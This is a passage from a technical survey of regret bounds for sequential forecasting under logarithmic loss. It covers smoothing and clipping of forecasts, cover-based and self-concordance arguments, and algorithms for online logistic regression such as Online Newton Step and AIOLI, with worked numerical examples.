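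A weight can add less than half a logarithm to the regret, though, if we know beforehand that it is small. In *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, Aggarwal (2026) studies forecasts that depend on every past input, each of which is randomly +1 or −1. The weight of the input seen j rounds ago is unknown but at most rⱼ in absolute value. Regret here is the expected loss minus that of the true probabilities.

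Aggarwal gives each weight its own prior variance, rⱼ², and its own cloud width. The centre of the cloud also moves from the true weight towards zero, since a little extra loss there buys a smaller KL divergence. The variance/8 limit then leads to a regret of at most

½ ln(1 + n₁r₁²) + ½ ln(1 + n₂r₂²) + …,

where nⱼ is the number of rounds in which weight j affects the forecast. If the permitted sizes are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total for 10,000 rounds is 13.6 nats, although 10,000 weights are in play. Nearly all of it comes from the first seven. A weight so small that nⱼrⱼ² is below 1 costs about as much to learn as to ignore. Aggarwal also proves that the leading factor of one half cannot be lowered in general. When many of the weights are too small to estimate well, however, the true regret stays below the formula by a fixed proportion.

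## The unbounded penalty and its repairs, 2006 to 2026

The 2004 curvature argument does not require the loss to be bounded, but it covers only experts whose forecasts lie strictly between 0 and 1, where the logit is finite. Many experts sometimes forecast exactly 0 or 1. A railway timetable does this if we read it as giving a probability of 1 or 0 to a train arriving in the next hour.

### What one forecast of 0 does

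Suppose a learner mixes two experts over 1,000 hours, giving each a prior weight of 1/2. One expert is the timetable, and the other always forecasts 1/2. The timetable is right in every hour except the 500th, when a strike stops a train it had forecast with certainty.

The timetable's total loss is infinite, and a learner who had copied it would have infinite regret. The mixture's loss stays finite because it gives the whole sequence at least half the probability that the constant forecast gives it. Over the first 499 hours the mixture loses 0.69 nats. By then the constant's weight is about 2⁻⁴⁹⁹, so the mixture loses 346.6 nats in the hour of the strike. The timetable's weight falls to zero and stays there however well the trains run afterwards, because Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it. The mixture therefore forecasts 1/2 for the remaining 500 hours and loses another 346.6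 nats.

A mixture has a finite loss if any expert with positive prior weight does. The usual regret bound also holds here. The mixture loses 693.8 nats and the constant forecast loses 693.1, so the regret is ln 2. But this is a poor result for a learner with access to a timetable that was right 999 times out of 1,000.

Some classes contain only experts that, like the timetable, give probability 1 to one sequence of outcomes and 0 to every other. For these classes, Shtarkov's sum is the number of different sequences that the experts forecast. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) uses this to show that the smallest worst-case regret over n rounds is at most v ln(n + 1), where v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the experts can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The optimal forecaster gives probability 0 to any sequence that no expert forecast,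 so if every expert is wrong at least once, the forecaster's loss is infinite too.

This bound assumes that the learner knows all the inputs in advance. Wu, Heidari and colleagues, in *Regret Bounds for Log-loss via Bayesian Algorithms*, show how much the regret can grow without that assumption. Each of their experts has a threshold w between 0 and 1, and forecasts 1 if the input x is at most w and 0 otherwise. If the learner knows the n inputs beforehand, the experts can produce only n + 1 different forecast sequences, and the regret is at most ln(n + 1), or 4.6 nats for 100 rounds. If the inputs arrive one at a time, an adversary can always choose x in the middle of the thresholds that have made no mistake so far. Either outcome then leaves some thresholds without a mistake, so the adversary can pick the outcome the learner thought less likely. After 100 rounds some expert has lost nothing,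 while the learner has lost at least 69.3 nats, which is the loss from forecasting 1/2 every time.

The unbounded penalty also invalidates standard proofs. *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance* (Bilodeau, Foster and Roy, 2020) points out that most results in online learning assume that the loss is bounded or at least Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded. Log loss is neither as a function of the probability.

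### Mixing every forecast with one half

The simplest repair is probability smoothing, which replaces a forecast p by (1 − μ)p + μ/2 for some small μ. If the outcome that occurred had probability x before smoothing, it now has probability (1 − μ)x + μ/2. This is at least (1 − μ)x, so smoothing adds at most −ln(1 − μ) to the loss in any round. It is also at least μ/2, so the loss is never more than ln(2/μ). With μ = 1/1000, smoothing costs at most about 1 nat over 1,000 rounds and caps the loss in each round at 7.6 nats. (The true maximum cost is about half a nat, because a forecast of 1 becomes 1 − μ/2.)

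The learner can smooth the mixture's final forecast or smooth each expert before mixing. For the timetable, the difference is large.

| Forecaster | Total loss over 1,000 hours (nats) |
|---|---|
| Timetable | infinite |
| Always 1/2 | 693.1 |
| Mixture of the two | 693.8 |
| Mixture, with its final forecast smoothed | 355.1 |
| Mixture of the smoothed timetable and 1/2 | 8.8 |

Smoothing the final forecast reduces the loss in the hour of the strike to 7.6 nats, but the mixture still excludes the timetable for the next 500 hours. If the learner instead smooths the timetable's forecasts before mixing them, the timetable keeps nearly all its weight.

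Foster and colleagues smooth only the final forecast in their algorithm for logistic regression, which is enough because experts with bounded weights and inputs never forecast exactly 0 or 1. Their regret bound gets worse as the smoothing parameter μ grows, but for other problems they need smoothing to cap the loss. One such problem is classification where the only feedback is whether the guess was right.

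The best μ depends on how often the expert is wrong. The smoothed timetable loses 8.10 nats with μ = 0.001. It would lose 7.91 with μ = 0.002, the best choice because it gives a surprise a probability of one in a thousand. Making μ too small raises the loss only a little, to 9.95 with μ = 0.0001. With μ = 0.1, however, the loss is 54.2, because the smoothing adds to the loss in every hour.

A learner who doesn't know how many rounds there will be can shrink μ over time. If μ is 1/(t + 1)² in round t, the product of the factors 1 − μ never falls below one half, so the total added loss is at most ln 2 for any number of rounds. The cap on the loss in a single round then rises slowly, reaching 14.5 nats in round 1,000.

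Laplace's rule is also a form of smoothing with a shrinking μ. After m rounds with k events, its forecast (k + 1)/(m + 2) equals the past frequency k/m smoothed with μ = 2/(m + 2). Samanta, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle*, write every add-constant rule as a weighted average of the past frequency and a uniform forecast.

### Clipping

Clipping replaces any forecast below δ by δ and any forecast above 1 − δ by 1 − δ, so the loss in each round is at most ln(1/δ). Clipping raises the loss only if the outcome that occurred had a forecast probability above 1 − δ, and the increase is at most −ln(1 − δ). This is less than 2δ when δ is at most one half, so clipping adds less than 2nδ to the total loss over n rounds.

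If δ = μ/2, clipping and smoothing cap the loss at the same value, can add at most the same amount to it, and turn the timetable's 0s and 1s into the same numbers. They differ on less extreme forecasts. With μ = 0.001, smoothing raises a forecast of 0.001 to 0.0015, while clipping leaves it alone. Clipping turns both 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ into 0.0005. This removes the sensitivity to tiny probabilities that Selten objected to, but also discards anything the forecaster knew about them.

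Clipping and smoothing also create different incentives when the organiser of a forecasting contest applies them to entries before scoring. Clipping keeps the score proper. A contestant who believes 0.0001 can't improve on reporting 0.0001, although any report up to 0.0005 scores equally well. Smoothing makes the score improper, because a contestant who wants the smoothed forecast to equal a belief of q must report (q − μ/2)/(1 − μ), which is more extreme than q. For a belief of 0.7, the best report is 0.7002 when μ = 0.001, a negligible difference, but 0.722 when μ = 0.1.

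In practice, then, clipping is a perfectly good repair. It does worse in proofs about large classes of experts.

### Replacing a large class by a finite one

An infinite class of experts is easier to handle if it has a cover, a finite list of forecasters that comes close to every expert in the class. A cover is accurate to α if, for every expert, some forecaster on the list stays within α of that expert's forecast in every round. For example, the fifty constants 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, ..., 0.99 cover all constant forecasts to within 0.01. A learner who mixes them has a regret of at most ln 50, or about 3.9 nats, against the best of the fifty.

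If a loss and its slope are bounded, nearby forecasts have similar losses, so little remains to be done. Under log loss, nearby forecasts can have very different losses. For example, if the best expert always forecasts 0.01 and the nearest member of the cover forecasts 0, one occurrence of the event gives that member an infinite loss and the expert a loss of 4.6.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book of 2006 deals with this by clipping, and Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Binary Alphabets and Large Classes of Experts*, do the same when an adversary chooses the inputs as the game goes on. Between δ and 1 − δ the slope of the loss is at most 1/δ, so two forecasts within α of each other differ in loss by at most α/δ. Adding the cost of clipping gives

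regret ≤ ln(size of cover) + nα/δ + 2nδ.

The factor 1/δ makes this bound loose. Suppose the experts have d parameters, so that a cover accurate to α has about (1/α)^d members. To keep the last term near d, δ must be about d/n. To also keep the middle term near d, α must be about (d/n)². The logarithm of the cover's size is then 2d ln(n/d). A finer argument uses the square of α/δ, which allows α to be (d/n)^(3/2) and lowers the coefficient from 2 to 3/2. Wu and colleagues attribute a coefficient of 2 to the clipping method in their 2022 paper and 3/2 in the longer version.

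Even 3/2 is too large, because the bound treats every round as if the forecasts were at the edge of the permitted range, where the loss is steepest.

### Smooth truncation

In 2022 Wu and colleagues removed the factor 1/δ by matching the smoothing to the accuracy of the cover. They replace each member g of the cover by

g̃ = (g + α)/(1 + 2α).

This is probability smoothing with μ = 2α/(1 + 2α). Let h be an expert that g follows to within α. If the event happens, h is at most g + α, so

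h/g̃ ≤ (g + α)/g̃ = 1 + 2α.

If it doesn't happen, 1 − h is at most 1 − g + α. Since 1 − g̃ = (1 − g + α)/(1 + 2α), the ratio (1 − h)/(1 − g̃) is again at most 1 + 2α. So g̃ loses at most ln(1 + 2α) more than h in any round, and this is at most 2α. A Bayes mixture of the smoothed members adds the logarithm of their number, which gives

regret ≤ 2αn + ln(size of cover).

The proof works because regret is one-sided. We need to limit how much better the expert does than its stand-in, but it doesn't matter if the stand-in does much better than the expert. A bound on the slope limits the difference in both directions, which is more than the proof needs.

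Neither constant can be smaller in general. If the class contains every expert whose forecasts stay between 1/2 − α and 1/2 + α, the constant forecast 1/2 covers it, so the logarithm is zero. Each of the 2ⁿ outcome sequences has an expert that gives it probability (1/2 + α)ⁿ, so Shtarkov's sum is (1 + 2α)ⁿ. The smallest possible regret is therefore n ln(1 + 2α), which is close to 2αn when α is small. The factor of 1 on the logarithm is also necessary, since some sets of N experts force a regret of ln N.

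The members of the cover needn't belong to the class, and they may use all the inputs seen so far. This freedom can reduce regret. In the longer version, Wu and colleagues describe finite classes of N experts for which the best possible regret is of order √(ln N), while a Bayes mixture of the experts themselves has regret of order ln N under any prior.

### Classes with d parameters

The bound gives concrete rates when each expert has a vector of d weights and its forecast changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. If the weight vectors have length up to R, a cover accurate to α needs at most (2RL/α + 1)^d members. With α = d/n, the regret is at most

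d ln(2RLn/d + 1) + 2d.

For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, L is 1/4, the maximum slope of the sigmoid. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and R = 3, the bound is 93 nats, while Foster and colleagues' theorem gives about 400 for the same class. But the cover has about 6 × 10³¹ members, so nobody could run the mixture as written.

The table compares only the leading terms.

| Argument | Leading term | Value for d = 10, n = 10,000 |
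|---|---|---|
| Clipping, slope bound | 2d ln(n/d) | 138 |
| Clipping, squared differences | (3/2)d ln(n/d) | 104 |
| Smooth truncation | d ln(n/d) | 69 |
| Bounded second derivative of the log-probability | (d/2) ln(n/d) | 35 |

The factor of 1 in the third row is the best possible for experts that can forecast 0, and the proof relies on ruling experts out. Wu and colleagues choose many weight vectors that are far apart. Each defines an expert that forecasts a small probability α on its own set of rounds and 0 on the others. For any two experts, one forecasts 0 in at least n/8 rounds in which the other forecasts α, and a single event in those rounds rules out the first. If α is a little above d/n, such an event is almost certain, so the data are enough to identify the right expert among roughly (n/d)^d candidates. The regret is then at least about the logarithm of that number.

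If the second derivative of the log-probability with respect to the weights is at most C, no expert is so fragile, and the factor falls to one half. For this case Wu and colleagues mix the experts directly, with equal weight on every vector in a ball slightly larger than the class. In a small ball around the best vector, the losses change to first order in proportion to the distance moved in some direction. In the half of the ball on the favourable side this change never raises the total loss, so the proof discards the other half, at a cost of ln 2. Within a radius of √(d/(Cn)), the curvature adds at most d/2. The resulting bound,

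(d/2) ln(2CR²n/d + 2) + d/2 + ln 2,

is 48 nats in the example. Kakade and Ng's bound is 32, but their argument requires the logit to be a weighted sum of the inputs, while this one does not. The condition on the second derivative is sufficient but not necessary. If the forecast is the absolute value of a weighted sum, and the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1, the log-probability has unbounded curvature near 0, yet the factor is still one half.

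### Self-concordance and very large classes

Some classes of experts cannot be described by a finite number of parameters. One example is the class of all functions on a p-dimensional cube whose forecasts at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them. The logarithm of the cover's size then grows like (1/α)^p. Balancing this against αn gives α = n^(−1/(p+1)) and a regret of order n^(p/(p+1)).

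Bilodeau and colleagues had already proved this rate in 2020, by a different route. The curvature of −ln p is 1/p², which has no upper limit, but the curvature can't change too fast compared with its own size. The third derivative F‴ of the loss satisfies

|F‴| ≤ 2(F″)^(3/2),

and for −ln p both sides equal 2/p³. Functions that satisfy this inequality are called self-concordant. In practical terms, moving p by 10 per cent of its value changes the curvature by a factor of at most 1.23, whether p is one half or one in a million.

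Their proof first reverses the order of play. The adversary must announce the probability p with which it will draw the outcome, and because log loss is proper, the learner can do no better than forecast p. A minimax theorem guarantees that this doesn't change the smallest worst-case regret. If the event happens, an expert who said f beats the learner by ln(f/p). Self-concordance lets Bilodeau and colleagues replace this by a function of the relative gap z = f/p − 1, namely

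z − |z| + ln(1 + |z|),

which is never smaller than ln(f/p) and whose slope is never more than 2. Moving the expert's forecast by α changes z by α/p, so the cost is at most 2α/p. This is huge when p is tiny, but the event then happens only with probability p, so its average contribution is 2α. A non-event contributes another 2α in the same way. The total is

regret ≤ 4αn + 3.2 ln(size of cover).

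The clipping analysis uses the steepest slope of the loss in every round, whereas this argument weights the steep slope by how rarely it matters. The next table gives the exponent of n in the regret for experts with p input variables. The clipping column uses Foster and colleagues' 2018 bound, the best before 2020, and both columns omit logarithmic factors.

| Input variables, p | With clipping | With self-concordance |
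|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 3/4 |

The 2020 proof doesn't supply an algorithm. Smooth truncation does, with smaller constants, though the two theorems define covers slightly differently.

For these experts the rate is the best possible. To prove it, Bilodeau and colleagues divide the inputs into small cells and let the true probability in each cell be either ε or 4ε. A learner needs about 1/ε observations in a cell to see one event there. With about (1/ε)^p cells, the learner can't tell which probability applies in most of them until n reaches roughly (1/ε)^(p+1), and until then each round adds about ε to the regret. The outcomes in the proof are drawn at random from one of the experts, so adversarial outcomes are harder than random ones by at most a constant factor.

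### Measuring distance by square roots

The size of a class's covers determines the best regret under squared and absolute error, but not under log loss if the covers measure differences in probability. This answers a question Rakhlin and Sridharan had asked. The counterexample uses two classes of experts in a game where each round has its own weight wₜ, and the squares of an expert's weights add up to at most 1. Experts in the first class forecast (1 + wₜ)/2, and those in the second forecast |wₜ|. The two classes have covers of similar size, but over 10,000 rounds the smallest worst-case regret is 10,000 × ln 1.01 = 99.5 nats for the first class and at least 256 nats for the second. Over n rounds, it grows like n^(2/3) for the second class instead of √n.

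The second class is harder because its forecasts lie near 0. If 171 of the 10,000 rounds have an event, the best expert forecasts 0.076 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, so it incurs no loss on the non-events. The learner can't know in advance which rounds will have an event.

Jia and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two forecasts by the difference between their square roots, and do the same for the probabilities of the event not happening. On this scale 0.0001 and 0.0004 are 0.01 apart, while 0.5 and 0.5003 are only 0.0002 apart, so a cover needs many members near 0 and 1 and few in the middle. For constant forecasts, about √n members are enough, which gives the familiar ½ ln n. The prior behind the add-half rule is also densest near 0 and 1, since it is uniform in the angle whose sine is √q.

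They prove that if the logarithm of the square-root cover's size grows like (1/α)^p, with p at most 2, then the smallest worst-case regret is n^(p/(p+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. For experts of the form (1 + w·x)/2, where w and x are vectors of any dimension with length at most 1, p is 2 and the regret is about √n. Earlier bounds based on covers in probability gave n^(2/3). Rakhlin and Sridharan already had an algorithm with regret near √n for this class, so the contribution is a general theorem that explains this rate.

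Jia and colleagues still clip the forecasts at the start of their proof, which loses a constant factor. This does no harm because 1/δ never multiplies the error of the cover.

When p is above 2, their upper bound is n^((p−1)/p), and their general lower bound no longer matches it. The 2020 bound can then be better. For experts with two input variables in the table above, it gives n^(2/3), whereas the square-root theorem gives n^(3/4). Square-root covers also fail to give the best regret for renewal processes, in which the chance of an event depends only on the time since the last one, as with a light bulb that someone replaces whenever it burns out. The best regret for these processes is of order √n, but the logarithm of the square-root cover's size is at least of order n.

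### Making the penalty steeper

Samanta and colleagues go in the opposite direction and add to the penalty. Log loss in bits is roughly the number of yes/no questions needed to identify an outcome. If the person answering may lie up to k times, more questions are necessary, and the loss for an outcome that had probability x becomes

log₂(1/x) + k log₂ log₂(1/x + c),

where c is a constant of at least 1. With k = 1 and c = 1, the loss for a forecast of 1/2 rises from 1 bit to 1.66, and for an outcome forecast at 0.001 it rises from 9.97 bits to 13.28.

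The regret is still logarithmic in the number of rounds. Samanta and colleagues use a learner that averages all constant forecasts, weighting each by an amount that falls exponentially with its past loss. For yes/no events, they prove a worst-case regret of at most 54 bits over 500 rounds when k = 1, and the bound grows in proportion to k. In simulated sequences where the event happens only in the last round, the regret grew logarithmically with the length of the sequence and was larger for larger k. A logarithmic regret bound therefore doesn't require the exact form of the logarithm in the loss.

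The extra term makes the loss improper. With k = 1 and c = 1, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 minimizes expected loss by reporting about 0.72. The best constant forecast in hindsight is therefore not, in general, the event's frequency, and Samanta and colleagues have to compute it numerically.

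## Online logistic regression, 2007 to 2026

Mixtures of weight vectors have small regret in logistic regression, but computing their forecasts requires averaging over every weight vector in every round. Most online learning programs instead keep a single vector and adjust it after each outcome. Much of the research since 2007 is about how much regret this adds and whether a fast program can avoid it.

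As before, there are n rounds and d weights, the inputs have length at most 1, and each weight vector θ is an expert that forecasts σ(θ·x). Here θ has length at most B, so the experts' logits lie between −B and B. This limits how confident an expert can be. With B = 3, forecasts range from 0.047 to 0.953, and with B = 10 they can be as low as about 1 in 22,000.

### Following the gradient

Online gradient descent starts with θ = 0. After each outcome, it moves θ a small step against the gradient of the loss, which is (p − y)x. If θ is then longer than B, the algorithm shortens it to length B. When the event happens, the step is in the direction of x, and it is larger if the forecast was low.

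Let θ be the learner's weights, g the gradient of the loss at θ, s the step size and θ* the best expert. Because log loss is convex in the weights, the learner's loss in a round exceeds that of θ* by at most g·(θ − θ*). The step changes the squared distance between θ and θ* by at most −2s g·(θ − θ*) + s²‖g‖², and ‖g‖ is at most 1. So the excess loss is at most the fall in squared distance divided by 2s, plus s/2. Summed over all n rounds, the regret is at most B²/(2s) + sn/2, which is B√n when s = B/√n.

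With B = 3 and n = 10,000, the bound is 300 nats, compared with 32 for the Gaussian mixture with ten weights. The argument uses only convexity and the limit on the slope, so it also applies to losses without curvature. To get regret that grows like ln n, the learner has to use the curvature of log loss.

The condition that most algorithms need is exp-concavity. A loss f is α-exp-concave if e^(−αf) is a concave function of the weights. For a smooth function of one variable this means that f″ is at least α(f′)² everywhere. When an event happens, log loss as a function of the logit has slope −(1 − p) and curvature p(1 − p), so the ratio is

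p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = p/(1 − p) = e^z.

For logits between −B and B, the smallest ratio of the loss's curvature to its squared slope is e^(−B), so the exp-concavity constant α can't be larger than that. This limit is about 0.05 for B = 3 and 0.000045 for B = 10. As a function of p, the probability given to the outcome that occurred, the loss has slope −1/p and curvature 1/p², so the ratio is 1 for every forecast.

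The ratio is smallest for confident mistakes, where the loss is almost linear in the logit. Because the curvature is so low there, smoothing the weights adds little to the 2004 bound. The low curvature is a disadvantage for gradient-based learners, though, because the slope barely changes and is therefore of little use for estimating how far away the minimum is.

Online Newton Step, which Hazan, Agarwal and Kale published in 2007, keeps a record of past gradients and takes shorter steps in directions where they have been large. Its regret is of order (d ln n)/α, or d·e^B·ln n. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and B = 3, this is about 1,850 nats, ignoring constants, which is worse than gradient descent. With B = 10 it is about two million, while forecasting 1/2 in every round loses only 6,931 nats in total. Foster and colleagues point out that the bound beats B√n only when B is well below ½ ln n, which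 is 4.6 here.

The exponential factor is unnecessary in one simple case. McMahan and Streeter (2012), in *Open Problem*, reported a regret of order √B + ln n for a problem with one weight and binary data. They asked whether logistic regression in general has a regret bound of ln n times some polynomial in B.

### A trap for within-class learners

A within-class learner must choose a θ of length at most B before it sees x. Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression: Tight Bounds for Stochastic and Online Optimization*, proved that as long as n is below about e^B, an adversary can force regret of order √(Bn) on any such learner with two or more weights, and of order B^(2/3)n^(1/3) on a learner with one weight. In that range of n, the curvature of log loss therefore gives within-class learners little advantage over gradient descent.

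The construction for two weights needs only three inputs. Take B = 50 and write θ = (u, v).

| Input | Share of rounds | Outcome | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1/50) | 99.2% | event | v/50 |
| (−1, 1)/√2 | about 0.4% | no event | (v − u)/√2 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | about 0.4% | no event | (v + u)/√2 |

A large v works better on the short input, and a small v works better on the two long ones. Hazan and colleagues choose the shares so that the best compromise is u = 0, v = 45. The expert then forecasts 0.71 on the short input. On the long ones it has a logit of 31.8 and is always wrong, so it loses 31.8 nats each time.

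At a logit of 31.8 the curvature of the loss is about 10⁻¹⁴, so moving u to the right raises the loss on one long input and lowers it on the other by the same amount. If the two inputs are equally common, u does not affect the average loss. If one instead makes up (1 + ε)/2 of the long rounds and the other (1 − ε)/2, the average loss has a slight slope in u, and the best expert moves far to one side. A learner with u on the wrong side incurs at least ε/20 more loss per round than the best expert.

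To find the right side, the learner must find out which long input is more common, which takes about 1/ε² long inputs. Fewer than one round in B has a long input, so the learner needs at least about B/ε² rounds. If the adversary sets ε near √(B/n), the game ends before the learner can tell, and an excess loss of order ε per round adds up to order √(Bn) over n rounds. If the loss were curved in u, the best u would be close to 0 and a wrong guess would lose only about ε² per round. With a single weight, the short input that balances the long one adds some curvature in the only direction available, so the adversary can force less regret.

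The proof gives a regret of only √(Bn)/1300, which is 172 nats for B = 50 and a billion rounds. The 2004 bound for the Gaussian mixture on the same problem is 27 nats. The proof also requires B to be at least 24, at which point the experts' forecasts go down to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. So the theorem settles the open problem for within-class learners, but it doesn't show that a company forecasting clicks with moderate weights should expect any harm from gradient descent.

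The data are easy to forecast, since the input determines the outcome. A learner that kept a separate add-half rule for each of the three inputs would lose less than 35 nats in a billion rounds, while the best expert would lose about 600 million. The problem is hard only because the learner must forecast with one of the experts.

### Averaging the forecasts instead of the weights

In 2018 Foster and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the learner forecast the average of the experts' probabilities. Suppose the learner gives equal weight to two vectors whose logits for today's input are 10 and −2. Averaging the vectors gives a logit of 4, or a forecast of 0.982, while averaging the probabilities gives a forecast of 0.56. If the event doesn't happen, the first forecast loses 4.02 nats and the second loses 0.82. The second loss equals the aggregating algorithm's bound, because log loss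 is mixable with η = 1 for any B.

The average of two sigmoids generally isn't a sigmoid. Suppose there is one weight, and two experts set it to 10 and −2. Their averaged forecast has a logit of 0.24 at x = 1, where the forecast is 0.56, and a logit of 0.37 at x = 0.1. For any single expert, the logit at x = 1 is ten times the logit at x = 0.1. The learner is therefore outside the class, so the 2014 lower bound doesn't apply to it.

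With a uniform prior, the regret is of order d ln(Bn), and Foster and colleagues call the change from e^B to ln B a doubly exponential improvement. The 2004 analysis gives the same rate, a connection they credit to Sham Kakade. It therefore already implied a positive answer to the open problem for learners allowed to predict outside the class, eight years before McMahan and Streeter posed it.

The ln B can't be removed for most values of B. Foster and colleagues' proof uses an adversary who keeps halving the set of remaining experts, as with the threshold experts in the last section. All the data lie at least ln(n)/B from a plane that separates events from non-events. An expert of length B perpendicular to that plane has logits of at least ln n on the correct side, so it loses at most n ln(1 + 1/n) ≤ 1 nat in the whole game. The adversary can make the learner guess wrong about (d/4) log₂(B/(5√d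 ln n)) times, and the learner loses at least ln 2 each time. The regret is therefore at least of order d ln B once B is much larger than √d ln n.

### What the average takes to compute

Foster and colleagues approximate the average with random vectors drawn from the learner's current weighting, using a random walk that drifts towards vectors with smaller past losses. The known bound on the steps needed for one draw grows with the twelfth power of the accuracy required. To keep the added loss below a constant over the whole game, the error must be about 1/n², which contributes a factor of n²⁴. The total usually quoted is B¹⁸n³⁷ steps, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁹ for a thousand rounds with B = 3. This counts only one draw per round, whereas the proof averages about n⁴ draws. Foster and colleagues say the algorithm isn't practical.

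In *Efficient Improper Learning for Online Logistic Regression*, Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020) went back to a single vector but let it depend on the current input. Their algorithm, AIOLI, makes two changes to Online Newton Step.

AIOLI differs from Online Newton Step first in how it approximates past losses. Online Newton Step uses the worst-case curvature, e^(−B), for every past round, although the loss is that flat only when the logit is near B and the forecast is wrong. AIOLI replaces each past loss with a parabola that touches it at the vector used in that round and lies below it for every expert. The parabola's curvature in the logit is p(1 − p)/(1 + B), the loss's true curvature at that point divided by 1 + B.

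The other change is that, just before each forecast, AIOLI adds two imaginary outcomes at today's input, one event and one non-event, and then picks the vector that minimises the total loss. The imaginary outcomes pull the forecast towards 1/2, strongly if past data contain little information about this input. If the input were always the same and AIOLI used the exact past losses without any other penalty, the forecast would follow Laplace's add-one rule.

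The imaginary outcomes matter most after a confident mistake. In the usual proof, the regret from one round is proportional to the square of the gradient's length, divided by the curvature recorded so far. The gradient is then long but the recorded curvature hardly grows, and this is where the factor e^B comes from. In the proof for AIOLI, one of the two gradient factors belongs to the outcome that did not occur. If the outcome that occurred had probability p, the two gradients have lengths proportional to 1 − p and p, so their product is p(1 − p), the curvature itself. The sum over rounds then grows only logarithmically, and for inputs of length at most 1 the regret is at most

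d(1 + B) ln(1 + nB²/(8d(1 + B))) + 1.

Jézéquel and colleagues also simulated data from the 2014 trap. AIOLI's regret grew logarithmically, while that of ordinary regularised logistic regression did not. They say AIOLI takes nd² + n ln n steps, but their own count of the steps needed to find each forecast includes a factor of B², so n(d² + B² ln n) is more accurate. For a thousand rounds with ten weights and B = 3, this is about 160,000 steps.

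A follow-up, *Mixability Made Efficient* (2021), treats events with more than two outcomes. The learner keeps a Gaussian weighting of the vectors, built from similar parabolas, and averages the forecasts of random draws from it. Drawing from a Gaussian is easy, so the computation falls to order n⁴. For a fixed number of outcomes, the regret is of order d(B² + B ln n), so the faster method again loses the logarithmic dependence on B.

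*Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction* (2026) adapts AIOLI to a moving target by giving older rounds less weight. It measures regret against a sequence of vectors instead of a single one. If these vectors move a total distance P, the regret is of order dB ln n + √(dBnP), again without a factor of e^B.

### Sampling with a Gaussian prior

In April 2026 Di Gennaro and colleagues returned to the full average and reduced its computation to about B³n⁵ while keeping the regret at d ln(Bn). They used the 2004 Gaussian prior, with standard deviation B for each weight, so the random walk has no boundary.

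The number of steps in the walk depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the function that describes the current weighting. The prior gives this function a curvature of at least 1/B², and each past round adds at most 1/4, the maximum curvature of log loss, so after t rounds the ratio is at most about B²t/4. Each walk starts from its position in the previous round and reaches the new weighting in about B small stages, so one draw takes about B³t steps. The proof requires roughly 32n³ ln(n/δ) draws per round, where δ is the permitted probability of failure, so the total over n rounds is of order B³n⁵ steps.

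With these settings, the smoothing, the imperfect draws and the finite number of draws together add only about 2 nats to the regret. The table shows the bounds for ten weights and 10,000 rounds, with only the leading term for Online Newton Step.

| Method | Regret bound, B = 3 | Regret bound, B = 30 | Order of the computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 300 | 3,000 | nd |
| Online Newton Step | 1,850 | 10¹⁵ | nd³ |
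| Average, uniform prior (2018) | 400 | 516 | B¹⁸n³⁷ |
| AIOLI (2020) | 227 | 2,542 | n(d² + B² ln n) |
| Average, Gaussian prior (2026) | 41 | 64 | B³n⁵ |

AIOLI's bound is only a little below gradient descent's in this example. The gap widens with n because gradient descent's bound grows like √n. Over a million rounds with B = 3, gradient descent's bound is 3,000 and AIOLI's is 411.

Di Gennaro and colleagues compared the methods on the first 2,000 examples of three standard classification datasets, each in five random orders. When they chose the regularisation by grid search, AIOLI and the average had similar log loss, with the average slightly ahead on the whole, and both did better than gradient descent and Online Newton Step. When they set the regularisation from B as the theory recommends, AIOLI was better for very small B and the average for larger B.

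The experiments used a small, constant number of draws per round, which reduces the computation to order n². For 2,000 rounds and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the proof would have required more than two trillion draws per round. The regret theorem therefore doesn't cover the program used in the experiments, though the results suggest that the proof requires far more draws than necessary.

### When no length is enough

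Every bound in the table grows with B. When a plane separates the events from the non-events, however, the Gaussian average also obeys the bound given in the section on weight smoothing, which depends on the margin m instead of B. For inputs of length at most 1, that bound holds once B exceeds

2(2 + √2) ln(2n)/(m√(d − 1)),

which is about 225 for ten weights, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds.

The proof uses a cone of vectors around the normal to the separating plane. Every long enough vector in the cone has a logit of at least ln(2n) on the correct side in every round, so it loses less than one nat in the whole game. The mixture therefore loses at most 1 + ln(1/p) nats, where p is the prior probability of these vectors. Under a wide Gaussian prior, nearly all vectors are long enough, so p depends almost entirely on the width of the cone, which the margin determines.

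The result agrees with the 2018 finding that ln B is necessary. The adversary in that work uses data with a margin of ln(n)/B, so the logarithm of the inverse margin includes a ln B term. The result is also connected to support vector machines, which choose the separating plane with the largest margin. Under a very wide prior, the most probable vector among those at least a given distance from misclassifying any point has the same direction as the support vector machine's. Gradient descent on separable data also converges to that direction, while its vector keeps growing.

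An adversary can force regret of order d ln B only by choosing the inputs. If the learner knows all the inputs in advance, it can fit the prior to them. *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (2024) uses such a prior to prove guarantees for logistic regression that hold for weight vectors of any norm. When the data are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its bound on the expected excess loss doesn't depend on that distribution.

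*Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (Wu and Szpankowski, 2026) studies inputs drawn one at a time from an unknown distribution, while an adversary still chooses the outcomes. Each expert divides the inputs into two groups, for example by a plane, and gives one probability to each group instead of using a sigmoid. If the possible divisions have VC dimension d, the regret is of order (d + 1) ln n, where the previous bound had (ln n)².

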